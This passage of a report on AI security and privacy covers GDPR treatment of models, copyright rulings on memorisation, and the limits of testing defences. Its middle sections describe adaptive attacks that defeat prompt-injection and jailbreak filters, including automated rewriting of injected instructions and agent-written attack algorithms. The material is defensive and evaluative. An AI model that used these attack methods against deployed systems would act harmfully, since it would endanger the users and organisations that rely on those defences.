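The developer has to keep records of all this. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. It can do so even if nobody has extracted anything from the model, and the patient doesn't have to prove that the model memorised her letter.

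### Erasure, access and later use

When a developer has processed someone's data unlawfully, that person can request deletion, and a regulator can order it without a request. In the EDPB's list of increasingly severe measures, a regulator can impose a fine or a temporary restriction, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

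Retraining without the data is the surest way to comply, because nobody can yet verify reliably that approximate unlearning has removed a record.

Access is even harder to provide, because the hospital can search its training files for the patient's name but cannot list everything the parameters store about her. The EDPB suggests letting people report prompts that reproduce their data, so that the developer can repeat the leak and try to fix it. It also suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them. People can then exercise their rights while the data are still in ordinary files, where deletion is easy.

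Unlawful training can also affect organisations that had no part in it. Suppose the hospital buys a model whose developer trained it on personal data without a legal basis. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the developer uses it | Regulators decide case by case; the unlawful training counts against a claim of legitimate interest |
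| The model retains personal data and another organisation uses it | That organisation should have checked, for example, where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| The model is anonymous before anyone deploys it | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training should not affect it |

Legitimate interest is a legal basis that doesn't require consent. An organisation relying on it must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve that purpose, and show that people's interests don't outweigh it.

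As the last row shows, an anonymous model can stay in use after a ruling that its training was unlawful. This gives developers a reason to train with privacy protections, but also to exaggerate how anonymous their models are. The EDPB warns that asserting anonymity is not enough, and regulators can still penalise the original training.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a dispute about coded data. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about the transfer. A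 lower court annulled that decision, but *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set the annulment aside.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the court's reasoning that opinions relate to the people who hold them, but that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient. The SRB still had a duty to inform people when it collected their comments, at which point it knew who they were.

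Under the ruling, some models may be personal data for the company that trained them and anonymous for a hospital that downloads them. But the ruling is less helpful for models that reproduce their training data than for coded spreadsheets. Deloitte needed a key that only the SRB held to identify people, whereas memorised text often includes the person's name, and anyone who can write a suitable prompt can obtain it.

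The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), dated 7 July, follows the Court in accepting that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October. The final version will replace advice from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under that advice, data count as anonymous if nobody can single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the draft replaces these criteria and adds an element on identifying people by inference. Opinion 28/2024 directs regulators to the most recent guidance on anonymisation, so the final text will affect how they judge models.

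On the same day in July, the EDPB adopted draft guidance on how developers collect data. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) advises developers to define precisely what data they need, skip websites whose operators clearly object to scraping, and filter or replace personal data before training.

The European Commission has proposed adding to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the addition, quoted in Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data under the GDPR* (2026), information about someone would be "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because one entity could identify that person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member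 states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal*.

The member states agreed with them. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position they adopted in October keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on coded data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also reports that companies could train AI on personal data, even if it is not coded, on the basis of legitimate interest, and that people would have a right to object.

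noyb's *AI* (2026), by a campaign group, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. The group also points out that the safeguards mentioned in the text already apply. Whoever is right about its breadth, the change would make unlawful training harder to prove, and so weaken one of the main grounds for ordering a developer to delete a model. It would not decide whether a model contains personal data.

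None of this is law as of December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and negotiations can start only after that. A committee's draft report in June would have deleted several of the proposed relaxations (Tar, 2026, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*).

### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a model contains the works used to train it. In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had output the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset.

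The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in a copyright case over song lyrics. It compared the models' outputs with the lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised them, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. It held that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are a reproduction, even if they exist there only as probabilities. German law lets developers copy works in order to analyse them, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover copies that remain in the finished model. The judgment was open to appeal.

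The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the photographs isn't one, even if training on them shaped its parameters. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

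The two courts reached opposite results partly because they had different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich court that the model reproduced the lyrics. Getty argued only that making Stable Diffusion had involved copying its photographs, not that the model contained them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had recovered about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so a claimant whose pictures were among them might have had a stronger case.

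Neither ruling settles the data-protection question. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, while the GDPR covers information about a person in any wording. A model that states in new words that a named patient has cancer does not copy the source text, but it still discloses personal data. The burden of proof also differs. GEMA had to prove memorisation of nine particular songs, whereas a developer that claims anonymity has to show that the risk is insignificant for everyone in its training data. A copyright judgment can still be useful evidence, because memorised song lyrics show that a model can memorise text.

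### Deletion orders in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had deceptively collected data from Facebook users, to delete any algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their pictures. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over children's data, as did the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over images from its shops.

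These orders don't depend on whether the model memorised its training data. The FTC aims to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used, so evidence that nobody can extract a photograph from the model would be no defence. Under the EDPB's approach, the same evidence could place the model outside the GDPR's scope.

Most of the American orders are settlements, so courts have rarely examined their reasoning. The orders also concerned specialised systems, which cost far less to rebuild than a large language model. In September 2025 the FTC asked seven companies that offer companion chatbots how they use and share personal information from conversations. Their answers could show whether the companies train models on these conversations, but not what a model has retained from them.

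## Testing defences and the limits of proof

Suppose a company offers the hospital a filter for its email assistant and reports that the filter blocked every injected instruction in a public test set. That result covers only attacks written before the filter existed. An attacker can download the same test set, buy access to the filter and reword an instruction until it gets through. To measure how well the filter stops such attackers, a tester needs adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

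### Broken image defences

Defences for image classifiers have failed repeatedly. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences that had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and supposedly withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model.

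Seven of the defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the model processes the image. Raising a pixel from 0.43 to 0.431 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. But raising the pixel to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, so the model is still vulnerable. For such cases, Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the extra step in place but calculated the gradient as if that step were absent. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031.

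Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because it is faulty rather than because the defence works. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so any failure points to a faulty attack. Developers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it doesn't cover every case.

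By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive testing, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and most of these added no robustness. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to fit their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

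### Language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Some of these target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's restrictions. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

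Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended system, and kept and modified the best. Two of the defences change the prompt, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapted attacks also beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Attacks beat MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% with that knowledge.

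More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks ample computing power and, against filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They were testing whether they could break each defence, not measuring the resources an attacker would need. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences limits what an agent can do the way CaMeL does.

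### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents have since weakened that conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code for published image defences and asked them to write working attacks. The best agent succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations. Another agent succeeded against 75% of 24 simplified implementations written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. The models tested are now old, so these figures are a baseline for comparing newer ones.

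*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent attack algorithms. An agent receives 33 published methods and their results, writes a new method, runs it, studies the outcome and tries again. The researchers gave the resulting algorithms full access to the parameters of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data. The best algorithm made the 70-billion-parameter version output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, although the agent had developed it on other models for a different task. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82% of cases. Most of the improvement came from recombining known techniques, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods.

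An attacker can also adapt with far less information. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injected instructions, giving it only the success rate of each version. It tested ten defences on agents built on five models. On the GPT-4o-mini agent, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Five defences stopped almost all the fixed attacks on this agent, and adaptation raised the success rate against all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. Attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action to the outside text, as when the manager asks the assistant to do whatever the finance director's email requests.

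Developers can use the same kind of automation to train a defence. *CoDeL* (2026) reports a defence trained against attacks that evolved along with it. AutoDojo's attacks, which were not part of its training, succeeded against it 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against Meta SecAlign, the strongest alternative tested.

Results for Meta SecAlign vary enormously with the attack:

| Attack on Meta SecAlign | Success rate | Source |
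|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from AgentDojo | 2% | Nasr and colleagues |
| AutoDojo, with feedback only on successes | 18.9% | *CoDeL* |
| Search adapted to the defence | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Algorithm written by an AI agent, with full access to the parameters | 100% | *Claudini* |

The tests also differ in other ways. In the last one, the attacker only had to make the model output one word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a task. Even so, a buyer who had read only the 2% figure would have badly misjudged the defence.

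### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts with one attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate were $p$, the probability of such a result would be $(1-p)^n$. The tester can reject any $p$ for which this is below 5%, which leaves

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%.

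If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A test in which no attack succeeds therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes the same number of attempts will almost certainly succeed. Keeping the attacker's chance below 1% over 10,000 attempts requires a success rate of about one in a million per attempt, and showing that by testing would take about 3 million attempts without a success.

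The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester tried ten randomly chosen scenarios 30 times each, the 300 attempts count as only ten when estimating how many other scenarios are vulnerable. The attack could still be able to work in as many as 26% of scenarios.

The 1% limit applies only to the attack the tester used. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks on agents, one defence reduced the success rate of three attacks to 0%, but two other attacks succeeded 66% and 46% of the time. An adaptive attacker looks for such exceptions, and however many times one attack fails, the failures do not limit the success rate of another.

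The result also applies only to the version tested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to jailbreaks can fall as well as rise between versions, and it advises operators not to rely on the previous version's assessment.

A single confirmed success shows that an attack is possible. Testers have to confirm it because the models that usually grade such tests make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

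The hospital should therefore ask the filter's vendor who attacked the filter, what they knew about it and how long they kept trying. Tests differ widely in how much effort they allow the attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, allows an attacker up to ten rounds of feedback against each defended agent, and a determined criminal could easily go beyond ten.

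### Vassilev's impossibility argument

If testing can't establish that a defence is complete, perhaps a proof could. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no complete defence exists. He builds on the incompleteness theorem of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. The argument has five steps:

1. An organisation's policy forbids some prompts. Its guardrails act as a checker, which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
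2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
3. Choose a large number $n$. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of $n$ bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts $x$, it is true that every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.
4. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some $x$. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an $x$, and output it. That program needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed number for its instructions, so it is shorter than $n$ bits. This contradicts the statement it has just verified.
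5. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that no checker can verify. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

The argument up to the fourth step follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, but it doesn't support the conclusion about guardrails. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the programs that output a prompt, whereas a guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. For example, a filter that searches for the word "morphine" perfectly enforces a policy that forbids every prompt containing that word, even though there are infinitely many such prompts and the filter can't prove anything about the programs that output them.

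Real systems also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A list of all the forbidden prompts would be a complete guardrail, but it would be far too long to store. Vassilev offers a separate theorem for this situation. Its proof has two cases. In one of them, the statement about program length is false, so the checker is right not to accept it, yet Vassilev treats this as satisfying the theorem.

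His argument about language is stronger. Real policies forbid meanings rather than words, and people can express a meaning in endless ways, such as through metaphor, role-play or a request built up over several messages. This is a good reason to expect any filter to miss something, but it is not a mathematical proof.

NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026, after *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published it. In the announcement, he says that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. NIST therefore argues against securing a system once and leaving it alone. It recommends that organisations constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails accordingly, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. The advice is sound, but the record of broken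 defences supports it better than the theorem does.

### A theorem about programs

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a limit that concerns safety itself in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper follows a finite rulebook and must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time.

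A program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and email a hospital's patient records to a stranger if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program. An attacker can replace this search with any other computation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by watching it do something forbidden, but no set of rules can certify every safe program.

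A time limit on programs makes the gatekeeper's task possible, but still difficult. If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and watch what it does. The gatekeeper can't always be right in much less time, because a program can contain a copy of the gatekeeper's procedure, run that copy on itself and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

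Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length.

The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that admits every safe program and no unsafe one, but a gatekeeper can still guarantee that it admits no unsafe program if it may also reject safe ones. The hospital could, for example, run only programs that contain no command for sending data. The Linux operating system similarly checks small programs that extend its core and rejects any that it can't prove safe. Such gatekeepers also reject useful programs. A very simple rule of this kind, which Pérez-Acle applied to small model systems, admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

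### Guarantees for narrow properties

Impossibility theorems of this logical kind rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. They don't prevent a developer from building one system so that a particular property of it is provable. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that such theorems rule out a 100% guarantee of security, which is too broad if it means that nobody can guarantee any security property. They also note that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or depend on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

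Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change within a certified radius alters a classifier's answer, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record. Both avoid the impossibility result by limiting what they guarantee. Smoothing cannot certify some images, and differential privacy does not protect facts that many records share. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are a narrower limit, because they concern particular networks and depend on cryptographic assumptions.

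A developer can prove such a guarantee only for a property that has an exact definition. The rule "Never send a file to an address outside the hospital" is exactly defined, and ordinary software can enforce it whatever the model does. Developers have to rely on testing and repeated updates for a rule like "Never give the manager a misleading summary", which has no exact definition. Vassilev's pessimism is probably justified for properties that can't be defined exactly, though his theorem doesn't establish it.

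### Robustness, accuracy and privacy

A model that labels every scan "clear" is perfectly robust, because no change to a scan can alter its answer, and perfectly private, because its answers reveal nothing about its training data. But it misses every tumour, so a figure for robustness or privacy is only useful alongside the same model's accuracy.

Defences can substantially reduce a model's performance. Both the robust image classifiers that Bunzel compared and the private language model VaultGemma were clearly less accurate than ordinary models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence against adversarial examples yet combines proof, practical robustness and scalability. Ma and colleagues found that most of the agent defences they tested either made the agent considerably less useful or left it insecure.

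A filter's operator balances missed attacks against wrongly blocked messages by setting how suspicious a message must be before the filter blocks it. If the manager receives 200 harmless emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, she loses two a day. At 0.1%, she loses one every five days, but the filter usually lets more attacks through.

Differential privacy can also help protect integrity, because it limits the influence of any training record, including a poisoned one. With $\varepsilon=1$, adding one poisoned document can make a given outcome of training at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. The protection weakens quickly as the number of documents grows, because the rule for groups multiplies $\varepsilon$ by that number. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, the factor is $e^{250}$, which is too large to be a useful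 limit. A useful guarantee against 250 documents would need an $\varepsilon$ of around 0.01, which requires far more noise.

Adversarial training may make a model less private. It fits the model to each training scan and to many altered versions of it, which can widen the gap between the model's loss on training data and on new data. The success of LiRA, the strongest membership inference attack, closely follows that gap. Adding differential privacy would limit the leak, but the combination takes a lot of computation, since each method alone already needs far more than ordinary training. A hospital that uses adversarial training alone should repeat its membership inference tests on the new model, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

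## What existing standards require and what they lack

Suppose the company selling the hospital its tumour classifier advertises that it uses the NIST taxonomy, holds an ISO certificate and is preparing to comply with the EU's AI Act. None of these claims tells the hospital how often an attack on the classifier would succeed. They also differ in force, because they refer to different kinds of document:

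- A taxonomy names and defines attacks, so that people can discuss them in the same terms.
- A guideline recommends defences or ways of working, and organisations are free to ignore it.
- A certifiable standard sets requirements that an auditor can check. A certificate records that an organisation or product passed the check.
- A law binds everyone it covers, and authorities can penalise those who break it.

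The hospital can make a guideline binding by writing it into its purchase contract, and EU law gives some voluntary standards legal effect.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the supplier assesses risks and makes someone responsible for them, but doesn't test the supplier's models by attacking them. A well-run company could therefore earn the certificate and still sell a classifier that fails on scans altered by an attacker.

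### Guidance in the United States

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues intend the new draft to give other standards and practice guides a common language, so its influence will depend on whether those documents use its terms.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, IR 8596, sorts desirable outcomes under the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Only one of its three areas, securing AI systems, concerns attacks on models, while the other two cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to use them in a fuller public draft.

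In SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025), Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni objects that the profile has no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another, but she still considers it useful for people with little expertise in AI security.

A third NIST project could have more force because it builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, such as rules on access and logging, that US federal agencies have to use. The project is developing overlays, which select and adapt the controls that suit one kind of system. An overlay could, for instance, extend an existing control on software integrity to a model's parameter files. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline from January, sets out plans for a general overview (IR 8605) and an overlay (IR 8605A) for organisations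 that use or fine-tune predictive AI, such as the hospital's classifier. NIST asked for feedback by 13 February so that it could prepare a first public draft.

Guidance on AI incidents is also at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621 on 2 November. US agencies now use the term "SI" for AI. IR 8621 reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which covered attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction. It imposes no duties, but it identifies future work, including updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, and clarifying which tasks fall to a model's developer, deployer and users.

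In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including notifying the government of incidents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and it excludes actions directed by an adversary. If hidden text in an email makes an agent forward a patient's file, that is not a control incident but a security incident of the older kind covered by SP 800-61, which NIST has not yet updated for AI.

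### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes several of these attacks a legal matter. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

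- data poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of the training dataset
- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical requirements, and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot to interpretation. It doesn't mention prompt injection, although a regulator could treat a hidden instruction as an input designed to make the model err, which the article does cover. Many assistants fall outside Article 15 because it applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety-related products, such as many medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. An assistant that only summarises a manager's email probably doesn't belong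 to either group.

The language model behind such an assistant comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. For the most capable ones, the Act requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the European Commission has not asked for standards on general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply.

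No supplier has to meet Article 15 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital's classifier is a medical device, so the later date would normally apply to it.

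One reason for the delay was that the standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them first by April 2025, then by August 2025. They missed both deadlines.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each of these standards against the Act once it is finished and, if it is adequate, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a supplier who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. A supplier may instead prove compliance in another way.

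EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October. It covers how a supplier runs its business, so following it doesn't show that a model resists poisoning or evasion.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The standard meant to support Article 15's paragraph on attacks is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, went to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the German consultation. As of June, CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the final text on 12 January 2027, after which the Commission would have to review it.

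The draft closely follows the wording of Article 15. The supplier first describes the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then chooses measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of these. It covers threats to generative models in about a page.

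Four pages cover testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. One clause deals with when in a system's life the supplier must test, which is useful because a model's resistance to attack can fall between versions.

The draft's stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings, which leaves little room for a threshold for each attack. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", suppliers can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that the measures don't guarantee protection against every attack.

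Some of the draft's definitions conflict with those in other documents. In the draft's scope and in Article 15, data poisoning means manipulating the training dataset, but the draft's definition also includes data that the system reads or retrieves in use. If someone plants a false drug dose in a reference collection that the hospital's assistant searches, that is data poisoning under the draft's definition, but not in NIST's taxonomy or this report, where data poisoning affects only training. A supplier that checks only its training data would therefore miss an attack that the draft's definition covers.

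NIST and Article 15 also define model poisoning differently. NIST's definition includes a malicious update sent during federated learning, for example by a hostile hospital. Article 15 refers to "pre-trained components used in training", which doesn't obviously cover such an update.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't specify how small the perturbation must be. It defines model evasion broadly enough to cover almost any attack that changes a correct answer, including one that uses a backdoor. Under these definitions, someone who wears a wig to get past an identity check is carrying out model evasion but not necessarily using an adversarial example.

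The draft also covers less than the original project outline. A project description published by BSI, the British standards body, included attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure, but the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An attacker with a stolen password could therefore copy the parameters of a classifier that had passed every test in the draft.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover that kind of risk for many digital products. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard for that law to 18 November. But the law excludes medical devices, so the hospital's supplier would have to rely on the security requirements in medical-device law.

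### International and industry documents

ISO/IEC 27090 is an international project on security threats to AI systems, and its companion, ISO/IEC 27091, covers privacy. Both only offer guidance, so an auditor couldn't certify a product against them. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC took their definition of data poisoning, with small changes in wording, from ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft. The European and international documents may therefore agree with each other but differ from NIST's.

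Standards for testing are less advanced than standards for management. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, lists 44 published international standards from the main ISO/IEC committee on AI and 48 in development. The published ones include the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. As of July, ISO/IEC 42119, a broader series on testing AI, was in development, as was ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data an incident report should contain.

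In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. It sets baseline requirements from design to disposal, such as keeping track of models and data, securing the supply chain and testing before release. An assessor can check whether a supplier has done these things. But EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a supplier that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act.

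Security teams also use catalogues of attacks. MITRE ATLAS lists attackers' techniques along with real cases, and the software-security group OWASP publishes lists of common risks in language-model applications. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the AI Act. A supplier can use it to find which controls address prompt injection, but still has to test whether they work.

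### From Article 15 to a test of one classifier

Suppose the supplier wants to show in 2028 that its tumour classifier meets Article 15 on adversarial examples, and that the draft standard has become final without major changes. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. The supplier describes where the classifier will run, who can change scans in the archive and what an attacker might want.
2. It decides which attacks pose a relevant risk and chooses measures, such as adversarial training or tighter control of the archive.
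3. It selects attacks for the test and states what the attacker knows.
4. It runs the test and compares the result with its acceptance criteria.
5. It documents the work and writes the instructions for use.

For a medical device of this kind, an outside organisation called a notified body would normally review the evidence. For most of the uses in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, suppliers assess their own systems. An imprecise test method is a bigger problem in those cases, because the company that chooses the test also benefits from passing it.

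The obvious measure for an assessor to use is the classifier's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under attack. Someone has to decide how much each pixel may change, whether to assume the attacker knows the parameters, which attacks to run and what result is good enough, because Article 15 doesn't specify any of this.

A pass mark is especially difficult to choose. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, so an attacker can spoil this share of its correct answers:

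$$\frac{78.80-62.12}{78.80}\approx21\%$$

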